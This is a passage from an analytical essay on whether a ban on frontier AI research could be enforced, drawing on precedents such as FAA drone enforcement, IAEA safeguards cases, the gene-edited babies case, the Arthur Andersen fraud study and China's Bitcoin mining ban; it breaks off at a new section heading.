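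The two guesses also differ by more than they seem to. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many people do research that matters at the frontier. If there are 30,000, a ban that deters 99.9% of them leaves 30, whereas if 1–10% of the effort survives, that is equivalent to 300 to 3,000 people. Thirty people in different countries could not do much together, but 3,000 would be enough to staff a large AI company.

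Isolation would slow hidden groups further. Researchers build on one another's results, so a group that cannot learn what others have found must rediscover it. Ten groups that each make one advance would all have ten if they published, but in hiding each has only its own. A hidden group also cannot openly sell a product or raise money from investors, and without money it cannot buy many chips.

*Against an AI Research Moratorium* reaches the opposite conclusion by considering how competing groups would respond to a pause. Each group could join, refuse openly, or "stealth-defect" by claiming to have joined while continuing its work. Groups that sincerely joined would lose power to those that only pretended, so the post predicts "a covert arms race conducted in a climate of fear" and says development would be unlikely to slow much.

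Several readers of the moratorium post disputed this in their comments. One pointed out that if the three leading labs stopped and the fourth continued in secret, progress would still slow, because the fourth lab was behind and secrecy would hinder it. Suppose the leaders are two years away from some capability and the fourth lab is a year behind them. If secrecy halves the fourth lab's speed, it needs six years to do three years' work, so the capability arrives four years later than it would have without the pause. If secrecy doesn't slow the lab, the delay is only one year.

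Another reader doubted that a lab could staff such a project. The lab would need people who could do the work and would never reveal that the company had lied about stopping. It could not safely ask candidates whether they would keep the secret, because those who said no would already know enough to expose it. The reader offered Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a possible counterexample, but did not know how many employees had known about it.

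A government's secret project would have fewer of these problems and might have a lot of computing power. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", published in July 2026, proposes that the United States and China slow AI development together and verify that both are doing so. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one participant cites a median estimate that a secret project would have the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and another notes that this figure doesn't account for detection. At half their peak speed, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in about a day and a half.

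Under Plan A, such a project would compete with legal ones that had far more chips. The plan depends on this advantage, because new algorithms would spread to secret projects but chips would not. Under a complete ban, there would be no legal frontier projects, so even a slow secret project could take the lead.

Automation could undermine the replies about staffing and deterrence, which assume that people do the research. An AI system has no career to protect, and a developer can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. Axios reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". Scher expects that by the time an international agreement took effect, AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. A ban could then deter 99% of researchers but slow hidden work by much less. The need for computing power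 would still limit hidden work. Some research needs surprisingly little, but Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so developers have to test them in larger experiments, which are easier to detect.

### Whether secrecy makes the work more dangerous

In Kokotajlo's scenario, a few dozen people inside the company must determine whether its most capable systems can be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and officials reads their reports and decides which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo guesses that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem, since outside scientists could study the models and criticize the company's safety arguments. Secrecy would also leave the same few people in control of a system that could give them unprecedented power.

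Insiders might not expose the project, according to the essay, because its leaders could tell the president about it early and present it as vital to national security. The president would then probably regard a whistleblower as a traitor. An independent reporting channel that can expose a company's secret may therefore fail if the government shares the secret.

*Why a research ban?* treats openness itself as a danger. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. If people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, measures to prevent superintelligence would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. On this view, the ban helps by making it harder for hidden researchers to share what they find.

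Kokotajlo used to think that openness was harmful too, because it would intensify the race between developers. The essay says he changed his mind because rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and because the Chinese government will probably learn what American labs are doing even if the American public does not. Similarly, the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while it was still secret from Congress.

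Kokotajlo compares secret and open development of the same technology, in an industry that is racing either way. A ban would replace a large open industry with a smaller hidden one. If danger is proportional to effort, and 1–10% of the effort survives, hidden work would have to be 10 to 100 times as dangerous per researcher for the ban to do no good. Carelessness and a lack of outside review seem unlikely to make that much difference. But danger may not be proportional to effort. If one well-funded project is enough to build a superintelligence that nobody can control, stopping other projects matters less. The fifth premise is therefore most plausible if the hidden work includes a large state project, and much less plausible if it consists of scattered individuals.

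### A duty to disclose, a licence and a ban

A duty to disclose does not forbid any research, so a company that obeys it keeps its models, its customers and most of its publicity. It has less reason to hide than a company facing a ban, though it may still want to hide particular facts, such as a trade secret or an embarrassing test result. Koonin doubts that anyone can verify limits on AI development around the world but recommends a disclosure duty within the United States. Frontier labs would record their models' capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents, and give a government body confidential access to the records, so rivals would learn nothing from them.

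Kokotajlo would make much more of this information public. Once a company's models reached set scores on certain tests, the company would publish its best internal results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was using. In Axios' *First look* (2026), a report on Plan A, he calls for transparency about "everything but the model weights", the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. He therefore accepts that secret work is dangerous and concludes that governments need more rules, including rules against secrecy.

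*Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence post by a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, argues that if outsiders could see all AI research, checking whether a company followed a rule would become "almost trivial". Researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and motive to report violations. The post concedes that such transparency would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property. Companies have more reason to evade a disclosure duty when it covers more of their research, or when they see signs that officials will restrict whatever they report.

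*Against an AI Research Moratorium* proposes the strictest kind of disclosure rule, under which all code and training data are open and concealment is a crime. It predicts that secretive developers would fall behind a community that shares everything. A reader pointed out that a secret lab could combine its own discoveries with everyone else's published research. Such a lab would have more to copy under a disclosure rule than under a ban.

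A licensing rule forbids certain work until the developer meets a condition. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the bill but recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute that would let companies develop more powerful systems once they had shown "a capable independent authority" that they could keep those systems under control. A licensed company can hire, advertise and sell openly, so a company that wants publicity has a reason to apply. An unlicensed company that launches a product reveals itself to the regulator. The companies with most reason to hide are those that expect a refusal or cannot wait for approval, and they may be the ones the regulator most needs to know about.

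A company that needs a licence only before release can lawfully use an unlicensed model internally for as long as it likes. If it needs the licence before training, officials must decide before anyone knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Belrose also expects labs that operate legally to exploit the definition of a frontier model, for instance by using fewer parameters more efficiently, which they could do openly.

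A ban gives developers no lawful way to earn money or recognition from the forbidden work. Marcus prefers a condition that companies can meet, because they then have an incentive to meet it, whereas only another act of Congress could lift the ban. But a ban does the most to cut hidden groups off from customers, investors and universities. A foreign government's secret programme does not need their support, and a national ban would not apply to it.

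## Cases outside AI where violators revealed themselves

Supporters and critics of a ban on AI research have to guess how developers would behave under it, but officials in other fields have already had to act on what violators made public. Drone pilots in the United States posted videos of illegal flights on YouTube, officials of Egypt's atomic energy authority published accounts of work that Egypt had not declared, and a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited the genes of two babies.

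### Drone pilots on YouTube

In early 2015, Americans needed authorization from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly drones commercially, but not as a hobby. *FAA Grounding Commercial UAS on Websites, YouTube* (2015), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes two men who came to the agency's attention through what they posted online. Steve Girard of Portland advertised aerial photography and listed his prices on his website. Jayson Hanes, a hobbyist in Tampa, posted his drone footage on YouTube.

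The FAA learned about Hanes from a complaint. WTOP's *FAA: Don't post drone videos on YouTube* (2015) quotes the agency's letter, in which an inspector wrote that the complaint cited YouTube as evidence and appeared to be valid. The FAA left Girard a voicemail on 3 March asking him to take his site down. He removed the prices, but the FAA kept calling.

Neither site was enough to establish whether its owner had broken the law. The same flight was legal as a hobby and illegal as a business, and an aerial video of Tampa does not show why someone was flying. Girard's price list was fairly good evidence of a commercial purpose. Hanes's case depended on whether advertisements on YouTube made his flights commercial. Wiley Rein reports that he had allowed them to run before his videos, while Engadget's *The FAA doesn't like you posting drone footage on YouTube* reports that he had earned nothing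 and that the FAA was looking into what had prompted its letter. By late March the agency had not fined anyone for unauthorized commercial flying.

On 8 April 2015 the FAA told its inspectors how to handle aviation videos posted online in Notice N 8900.292, *Aviation-Related Videos or Other Electronic Media on the Internet* (2015). Alan Armstrong Law quotes the main instructions in *FAA Director of Flight Standards Service Issues Notice Relating to Enforcement/ Education*. Inspectors had to authenticate a video, and even then it was "ordinarily not sufficient evidence alone" to establish a violation. They had "no authority to direct or suggest" that a video must be removed. Posting on a video site did not automatically make a flight commercial. The notice encouraged inspectors to educate pilots and take legal action only when safety required it, and supplied a standard letter for the purpose.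 It expired after a year, but the FAA planned to move the policy into its permanent guidance.

The limit on removal requests made sense for an agency that needed evidence, whether or not that was the reason for it. An inspector who gets a video taken down loses a lead and discourages other pilots from posting. The notice allowed inspectors to keep videos for use in later cases.

Pilots kept posting videos of their flights, and *For the Record*, a column by a lawyer at the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), reports that FAA investigations increasingly began with a complaint about an online video. This is one lawyer's impression, without figures. According to the column, the videos are useful to investigators because the account may carry the pilot's name or picture, and the footage may include a registration number or a radio call. Occasionally a video is central to the case. After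 one appeared online, the FAA revoked a helicopter pilot's certificate, and at a 2009 hearing an expert used the footage to explain why the pilot could not have handled an emergency. A clip can also mislead, and the unedited version sometimes clears the pilot.

Michael DiCiurcio, who ran the YouTube channel Philly Drone Life, supplied much better evidence than Hanes had. According to the National Law Review, the FAA sent him a warning letter in October 2019 and counselled him in November. He then committed at least 26 violations between December 2019 and August 2020. Some of his videos included the screen of his ground control station, which displayed the drone's altitude, distance from him and position on a map. Inspectors therefore did not have to work out the drone's location from the scenery.

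Even so, the case took years. In February 2024 the federal government sued DiCiurcio for $182,004, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *South Philly drone pilot and YouTuber hit with $182,000 federal lawsuit* (2024). A court issued a preliminary injunction that month and later punished him for contempt when he violated it. In January 2025 he admitted the allegations and agreed never to fly a drone in the United States again, according to *Consent Judgment Entered Against Philadelphia Drone Flyer For Violations of FAA Regulations* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2025). He also agreed to take down the channel, which an inspector could not have asked him to do under the 2015 notice.

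DiCiurcio probably kept filming after the warnings because he flew to make the videos. AI developers would be harder to catch through what they publicize, because they can benefit from a model without showing it to anyone.

The FAA still needed a way to identify pilots who posted nothing. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that FAA inspectors relied on local police, some of whom did not know what information to share. The FAA then required most drones to broadcast their identity and location by radio through a system called Remote ID, which the agency compares to a digital license plate. The rule was due to take full effect in September 2023, but the FAA enforced it leniently until 16 March 2024, according to DroneLife (2024).

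Remote ID is a form of mandatory reporting, and the reports are useful only to officials who can read them. GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that the state, local and tribal police agencies it contacted knew little about the system. By January 2026 the FAA had built an interface that let authorized users look up a drone's registration, but GAO was still waiting to hear about a companion app that the Department of Homeland Security had expected to finish in August 2025. A pilot can avoid Remote ID by flying a drone that does not transmit, so officials also need a way to detect drones that does not depend on it. In November 2026 the US government announced a process for deploying equipment that detects, tracks and disables unauthorized drones, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026).

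Penalties became stricter at about the same time. Since January 2026 inspectors have had to take legal action over flights that endanger the public, violate airspace restrictions or further another crime. The FAA then created the DETER programme through a Federal Register notice, and it took effect in April. It offers individual first-time violators a reduced penalty if they admit liability, give up their right to appeal and pay within ten days. This looks like the discount for self-reporting that Kaplow and Shavell modelled, but the FAA offers it only to pilots it has already caught. The discount can therefore speed up settlements, but it gives undetected violators no reason to come forward.

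The cases the agency now highlights do not seem to depend on publicity. The FAA (2026) reported that in 2025 it fined operators for 18 flights and suspended or revoked eight pilots' licences. It described eight of these cases. One drone hit a paraglider, and the others flew over crowds, near a stadium, near firefighting aircraft or close to Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate. In all eight, someone on the scene could have reported the drone.

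### Undeclared nuclear work in Egypt and South Korea

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check that nobody diverts the material to weapons. Egypt joined in 1981 and made its first declaration in 1982. According to Arms Control Today's *IAEA: Egypt's Reporting Failures 'Matter of Concern'*, current and former officials of the Egyptian Atomic Energy Authority published documents that pointed to nuclear work missing from Egypt's declarations. The IAEA examined these documents and raised the matter with Egypt in September 2004.

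The documents gave the agency questions to ask. To learn how much material Egypt had and what it had done with it, inspectors had to visit the sites, take samples and compare them with Egypt's account. On 14 February 2005 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported what they had found:

- Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, a compound one step away from the material that enrichment plants use. It had also left out 3 kilograms of uranium metal and about 9 kilograms of thorium compounds.
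- Between 1990 and 2003 it had carried out 16 undeclared experiments in which it irradiated small amounts of natural uranium in its research reactors. Irradiation produces plutonium, but Egypt had not extracted any.
- In 1987 it had tested an unfinished pilot plant for separating plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel, without declaring the tests or the material.

The inspectors also had evidence from environmental sampling, in which they analyse traces of material collected from surfaces. In 2001 the agency had asked Egypt about particles from its hot cells, shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. Egypt replied in 2003 that the particles came from contaminated reactor water. Penketh (2005), in *Egypt carried out secret nuclear tests*, credited environmental sampling over the previous four months with exposing the experiments. ElBaradei's report instead traced the investigation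 to the published documents. The particles indicated activity in a particular room but could have had an innocent cause, while the documents described work that Egypt then had to account for.

ElBaradei called Egypt's failures "a matter of concern" but found no sign of a weapons programme. Egypt put the continuing experiments under IAEA monitoring and suffered no penalty. Egypt said that it and the agency had "differing interpretations" of what it had to declare. That disagreement could explain why the officials published. Goldschmidt (2009), in *The IAEA Reports on Egypt*, writes that Egypt's atomic energy authority told the IAEA in 2004 that it lacked the power to control all nuclear material in the country. The people who wrote about the experiments may not have known what Egypt had declared.

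Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, writes that a nationwide search Egypt began after October 2006 found more undeclared material, which the papers had not revealed. In 2007 and 2008, environmental samples from the Inshas nuclear site contained particles of highly enriched uranium, whose origin the IAEA had not identified. Goldschmidt saw no grounds to infer deliberate concealment, but he criticized the IAEA for having published nothing about its checks in Egypt since February 2005. Neither he nor Arms Control Today reports whether Egyptian scientists published less afterwards.

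The IAEA was investigating South Korea in the same months. Its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) explains how each undeclared activity came to light, so readers can compare published information with other sources.

| Undeclared work | What brought it to light | When South Korea acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium separation, 1982 | Environmental samples | March 2004 |
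| Laser enrichment of uranium, 2000 | A declaration required by a new agreement | August 2004 |
| Production of uranium metal, 1980s | Inspections, for part of the work | Between August and November 2004 |
| Chemical enrichment of uranium, 1979–1981 | An IAEA enquiry based on open sources | October 2004 |

Open sources led to only one of the four, the chemical experiment, which was probably the least worrying. It had raised the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from about 0.71% to 0.72%. The laser experiments had raised it to as much as 77%, though they produced only 200 milligrams of enriched uranium in all.

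South Korea had refused to let inspectors visit the laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003. An agreement called the Additional Protocol took effect there in February 2004, and inspectors entered the centre the next month. South Korea said they could take samples only after it had submitted its first declaration under the protocol, and it disclosed the experiments in that declaration. The government said it had discovered the experiments only in June, but it would also have known that samples might soon expose them.

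Physical evidence could take years to produce an answer. Inspectors found two particles containing plutonium in November 1997 but treated the result cautiously because the sampling technique was new. When they raised the matter in 1999, South Korea did not admit to separating any plutonium. It admitted doing so more than four years later, after further samples had confirmed the first result.

A diplomat told Penketh that Egypt's case was "much less" serious than South Korea's because Egypt had not enriched uranium. Yet South Korea also avoided a penalty. The IAEA's Board of Governors (2004) shared ElBaradei's view of the reporting failures and ended its discussion in November without referring South Korea to the UN Security Council.

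### Gene-edited babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, edited human embryos to disable a gene that HIV usually needs to infect cells. Twin girls born from the embryos were a few weeks old when the public learned of them in November 2018. To prepare for the announcement, the scientist had given the Associated Press an account, recorded videos for YouTube and arranged to speak at a conference on genome editing in Hong Kong.

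The scientist entered the trial in China's clinical trial registry on 8 November, long after it had begun. Antonio Regalado of MIT Technology Review found the entry and was the first to report the trial, on 25 November. The Associated Press story and the videos followed within hours. China's health authorities ordered an investigation the next day, and the university said it had known nothing. Some foreign scientists had known for months, but none of them made it public. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate, had received an email about the pregnancy in April and replied that he would rather not be kept informed.

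The announcement did not prove that the experiment had worked, because He Jiankui had published no paper and no independent laboratory had tested the twins. On 28 November he presented data at the conference and disclosed a second pregnancy. Investigators from Guangdong province then had to establish how he had done it. In January 2019 they reported that he had forged an ethics approval and arranged for other people to take blood tests in place of his volunteers, neither of which the videos had disclosed.

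Chinese rules already forbade the procedure but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. By then a third gene-edited baby had been born.

The forged approval makes it hard to believe he thought all his work was lawful. He hid the work from officials while they could have stopped it and publicized it once the twins were born, apparently expecting acclaim. This timing limits what regulators can achieve by watching for announcements. The FAA could still stop DiCiurcio's next flight, but no penalty could undo the editing of the embryos. Similarly, a regulator that learns of a forbidden AI model from its launch is too late to prevent its training.

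The prosecution did not end this kind of publicity. In June 2019, while He Jiankui's case was still unresolved, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov told *Nature* that he also wanted to implant gene-edited embryos. He later said he would wait for official approval. In 2021 China made implanting such embryos a crime in its own right. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and was soon promoting new gene-editing research on social media. Any researchers who responded to the prosecution by continuing in secret would be missing from public accounts like these.

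### A secret project inferred from missing papers

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred the existence of a secret project from a gap in scientific publishing. In 1940 he had discovered that a heavy atom can split without being struck by a neutron. When he searched foreign journals for newer work on nuclear fission, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He suspected that the research had become secret because it could lead to a weapon, and he wrote to Stalin.

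He was right about the Americans. Researchers at the University of California had discovered plutonium in December 1940 and sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*. Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that the details were not published until after the war. In 1946 the US army proposed relaxing its wartime restrictions so that scientists could publish work that no longer endangered national security (APS News, 2024).

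Flyorov could interpret the lack of fission papers because he knew what normal publication looked like. Physicists in several countries had competed to publish their fission results, so he would have expected more papers. But the gap could also have had other causes, since war takes physicists away to other jobs and governments censor subjects unrelated to bombs. TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice. A reader who counted only the missing fission papers could have mistaken a general shortage for a weapons project. The same TIME item also stated that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, which was a more direct clue than the missing papers.

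Flyorov could not tell from the absence of papers where the work was happening, how large it was or how close anyone was to a bomb. Spies were better placed to find out. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*, Soviet intelligence had learned of large British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. According to a note in the Wilson Center's digital archive, both intelligence reports and Soviet scientists prompted the small weapons programme that Stalin began in late 1942 or early 1943. Flyorov's letter therefore supported what the Soviet government had already heard independently from its spies, and it is hard to say what the letter would have achieved without their reports.

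Some researchers have proposed monitoring AI papers for similar gaps. But leading developers have already stopped publishing many technical details for commercial reasons, so it would be difficult to tell if a developer was withholding details to hide a violation.

### The violators nobody noticed

People can study Girard, DiCiurcio and He Jiankui because someone noticed them. A collection of such cases can badly misrepresent violators in general. Suppose 1,000 people break a rule and 100 of them publicize it. If officials catch 60% of those 100 and 2% of the 900 who keep quiet, they catch 60 people who publicized the violation and 18 who did not. The other 922 would not appear in the records, so anyone who studied the 78 known cases would find that more than three-quarters of the violators had publicized what they did, although only a tenth of all violators had.

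Drone enforcement suggests how much officials can miss. Although the US has more than a million registered drones, the FAA reported fines for only 18 flights in its 2025 account. Scripps News' *Drone crackdown* (2026) reports that authorities had seized more than 500 drones by 2 July 2026, about three weeks into the football World Cup. The figures are not directly comparable, because seizing a drone takes less proof than fining its operator and the tournament brought extra flight restrictions. Still, the difference is so large that closer surveillance probably explains some of it.

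The violators who stay hidden may also be the more serious ones. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Investigating Egypt and Taiwan* reports that the agency began strengthening its inspections in the 1990s because secret weapons programmes in Iraq and North Korea had exposed weaknesses in the existing system. Those governments had far more reason to hide their work than the Egyptian officials who wrote about small experiments. If the same is true of AI, regulators who rely on developers' publications would tend to find companies that misunderstood a rule or thought it unimportant, and miss those that knowingly broke it.

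Regulators who find violators through their advertising also have trouble observing what those violators do after enforcement. When Girard deleted his prices, the FAA could not tell from the website whether he had stopped selling photographs or only stopped advertising them. A fall in advertisements could mean that pilots were obeying the rule or that they were finding customers by word of mouth. To find out which, officials would need to check pilots who had not drawn attention to themselves, for example through random inspections.

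## Statistical studies of hidden violations and of activity after a ban

Officials can also use random inspections to estimate how many violations they normally miss. Suppose a regulator licenses 10,000 operators and catches 100 violators a year through complaints and online posts. It then picks 500 operators at random, inspects each one thoroughly and finds 20 violators, or 4%. If the sample is typical, about 400 of the 10,000 are breaking the rule and the regulator normally catches one in four. With a sample this small, the true number of violators could plausibly be from 260 to 610.

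A regulator that chooses whom to inspect by lottery is as likely to pick quiet violators as conspicuous ones. It will still miss violations that even a thorough inspection cannot detect, and anyone who never applied for a licence. A regulator of frontier AI might have only five or ten companies on its list. That is too few for a useful sample, but the regulator could inspect them all.

Where no regulator has inspected at random, researchers can look for an event that suddenly put some companies under much closer scrutiny than others. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses one such event, the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, to estimate how much fraud large American companies hide.

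### Fraud at Arthur Andersen's former clients

In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large US listed companies, including the energy company Enron. When Enron's accounting scandal broke that autumn, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion, and they soon had to change auditors. The new auditors had good reason to look for anything Andersen had missed. So did journalists and short sellers, traders who profit when a company's share price falls.

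Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The companies could not have foreseen Andersen's collapse, so the extra scrutiny that followed it came too late to deter this misconduct.

In any group, the share of companies caught equals the share that commit fraud multiplied by the chance that fraud comes to light. The study assumes that Andersen's clients were as likely as other companies to commit fraud, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. The share committing fraud then cancels out:

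normal detection probability = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

Restatements, in which a company corrects its earlier accounts, are the easiest example to follow because there were so many. The study's totals imply that about 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) restated their accounts for reasons more serious than a clerical error, compared with about 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection probability of 34%, so normally about two companies escaped notice for every one that had to correct its accounts.

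The study repeated the calculation for three kinds of alleged fraud. One kind is cases pursued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

| Type of misconduct | Cases compared | Detection probability | Companies eventually caught, average year | Estimated share of companies involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
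| Accounting restatements | 168 | 34% | 13.5% | 41% |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% | 3.4% | 10% |
| Accounting misconduct pursued by the SEC | 59 | 52% | 2.6% | 8% |

The last column divides the share of companies caught by 33%, the study's best estimate of the detection probability (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%). The main result is that 10% of large listed companies were committing securities fraud in an average year between 1998 and 2005 (interval: 7% to 14%). This is alleged fraud, because the companies settled before any court ruled on whether they had intended to deceive.

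The 10% estimate also depends on the choice of detection probability. The 33% comes from restatements and frauds that auditors exposed. If Dyck and colleagues had used the 47% for shareholder lawsuits, they would have estimated that about 7% of companies were committing securities fraud. They preferred the lower probability because some lawsuits concern matters such as secret price-fixing, which a new auditor would probably not find. Former Andersen clients may therefore have kept some of these frauds hidden, which would make 47% too high.

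If the extra scrutiny missed some fraud, the true detection probability is lower than the estimate and fraud is more common than estimated. The other assumption is that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. If Andersen was a lax auditor, its clients may have had more fraud to find, which would make the estimated detection probability too low. Dyck and colleagues checked eight indicators of fraud for 1998–2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Four of these indicators count only misconduct that somebody eventually caught, but the other four estimate the likelihood of fraud from the companies' accounts.

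Dyck and colleagues also compared the two groups in 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference in how many were caught. If new auditors had only exposed frauds a little earlier than usual, fewer frauds should have surfaced at the former Andersen clients in those years.

Most of the results changed little when the study left out particular industries or regions, but the estimate for frauds exposed by auditors rose from 29% to 59% without communications and transport companies. These companies made up a larger share of Andersen's clients than of other auditors' clients. Only about seven of the 21 frauds were at former Andersen clients, so a few companies could change the estimate considerably. A 2014 draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, had estimated that only a quarter of frauds came to light and that one in seven large companies was committing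 fraud.

Other methods also suggest that a lot of misconduct stays hidden. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey of finance chiefs and a model based on company accounts, both of which put the share of companies misrepresenting their performance at 18%. Another model suggests that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6% of this manipulation is discovered. These last figures probably include much milder conduct than the lawsuits do.

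The one-in-three estimate cannot simply be applied to AI. Large listed companies must publish accounts and pay outsiders to audit them, and investors lose money when the accounts are false. AI developers have no equally established system for auditing their training compute or safety tests, which suggests that officials could miss more than two-thirds of violations in those areas. But a regulator can watch each company more closely when there are ten of them rather than 2,757.

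Large data centres would help officials discover that a developer is training models, but not whether it counted its operations honestly or left a bad test result out of a system card. Those violations resemble accounting fraud, which went undetected at companies with visible offices and factories. Researchers could not repeat the Andersen calculation for frontier developers, because with ten companies a single discovery would change the rate by ten percentage points.

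### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

A ban on large AI training runs would target an activity that needs many machines and a lot of electricity. The closest precedent is China's June 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining. Miners compete to solve mathematical puzzles with specialized computers, and the winners earn new bitcoins. According to Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, Beijing cited threats to financial stability and energy conservation as reasons for the ban.

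The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance tracks each country's share of the computing power used to mine bitcoin. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021) reports that China's share was already falling before the ban, from 75% in September 2019 to 65% in April 2020 and 46% in April 2021. In July and August 2021 it was close to zero. It then jumped to 22.3% in September and was 21.1% in January 2022, according to the centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

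These figures are estimates based on data from mining pools. Most miners join a pool, which combines its members' computing power and shares out the rewards. Members' computers connect to the pool's servers, so the pool can see their internet addresses and estimate which country they are in. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, a few pools added up their members' computing power by country and sent the centre the totals. These pools accounted for only 32% to 38% of the world's mining, and the centre assumed that the rest had the same geographical distribution.

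The mix of participating pools could distort the shares. Most had been based in China, and one focused on the United States joined in early 2021, so some of the apparent fall to 46% may have come from the change in the sample.

Miners can also disguise their location by connecting through a server in another country. The Cambridge centre thinks this explains much of the sudden return in September 2021, since miners are unlikely to have found or built enough hidden sites in a month. Many had probably never stopped, but connected through foreign servers during the crackdown and switched to Chinese ones when they felt safer. Disguising their location this way slowed their connection to the pool, which made them more likely to lose a reward to a rival.

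Ireland's figures fit this explanation. The Cambridge centre knows of no significant mining there, yet Ireland's recorded share of global Bitcoin hash power was 4.68% in August 2021, according to Blockworks' *China’s Global Bitcoin Hash Power Slips to 0%, Here’s Why*, and 1.97% the following January. The figures do not identify which country the disguised miners were in.

Many miners did switch off, since the computing power of the whole network fell sharply, which would not have happened if miners had only disguised their location. It reached a low of 57 exahashes per second on 27 June 2021 (an exahash is a billion billion attempts at a puzzle). By December it was back to 194, almost as high as before the ban. The fall in China's share from 46% to 21% therefore means that mining there had fallen by slightly more than half, if both shares are roughly right.

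Hidden mining also grew after September, although China's share fell slightly. The Cambridge centre's figures imply that computing power in China rose by nearly a third, from 30 exahashes per second in September to about 40 in January. A regulator that watched only the share would have missed this growth.

Some of the mining moved abroad. Blockworks reports that the US share of mining rose from 16.8% in April to 35.4% in August and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%. But if all Chinese mining had stopped and no machine had moved, the US share would still have risen to about 31%, because the world total would have shrunk. US computing power is better evidence of relocation. It rose from 26 exahashes per second in June to 71 in January, although it had been growing before the ban and some of the machines were probably new.

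The miners' precautions suggest how they expected officials to search. According to the Cambridge centre, they used off-grid electricity and spread their machines over many small sites. A miner would do this to keep inspectors from noticing an unusual electricity load or a large building, and would use a proxy server to hide internet traffic to a mining pool.

Malaysia's campaign against cryptocurrency miners who steal electricity shows how much work it takes to find their sites. Police working with the national electricity company seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, or about 25 per raid, according to ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). Officials made only 629 arrests, and the energy ministry has linked the thefts to about 14,000 sites over five years. Malaysia was not enforcing a ban on mining, so miners who paid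 for their electricity were not targets.

China's ban was still in force in November 2025, when Reuters reported that the country had about 14% of the world's Bitcoin mining. CryptoQuant put the figure at 15% to 20%. Particle.news' *China Reemerges as No. 3 Bitcoin Mining Power* notes that the 14% estimate combines pool data with sales of machines and the software they run. The gap between 14% and Cambridge's 21% is therefore not good evidence that mining declined.

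Sales of mining machines are useful evidence because miners do not control their suppliers' accounts. Canaan, which makes the machines and can legally sell them in China, earned 2.8% of its revenue there in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. Reuters attributes the recovery in mining partly to cheap electricity in regions such as Xinjiang and to local governments that had built too many data centres. Local officials may have known about some of this mining and tolerated it.

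Outsiders still find it hard to tell when enforcement tightens. In December 2025 a former Canaan executive said that mining farms in Xinjiang were closing one after another, and pointed to a sudden fall in the Bitcoin network's computing power. Burleson (2025) reports in *Bitcoin Mining Network Rebounds After Scare in Xinjiang, China* that the network then recovered.

Frontier AI training would be harder to hide than cryptocurrency mining. Each mining machine can work alone, so miners can split 10,000 machines among hundreds of sheds. The chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results, so developers normally put them at one or a few sites. A ban on the largest runs might therefore leave much less hidden activity than China's mining ban did. Smaller experiments and everyday use of a finished model are easier to spread out.

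Unlike AI companies, cryptocurrency miners lose nothing by staying quiet, because the network pays them automatically and they need no customers. But miners must connect to an outside network to get paid, and the Cambridge centre got its data from those connections. A secret training run needs no such connection, and there is no public record of the world's total AI computing that would show a fall.

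### Companies that report their own violations

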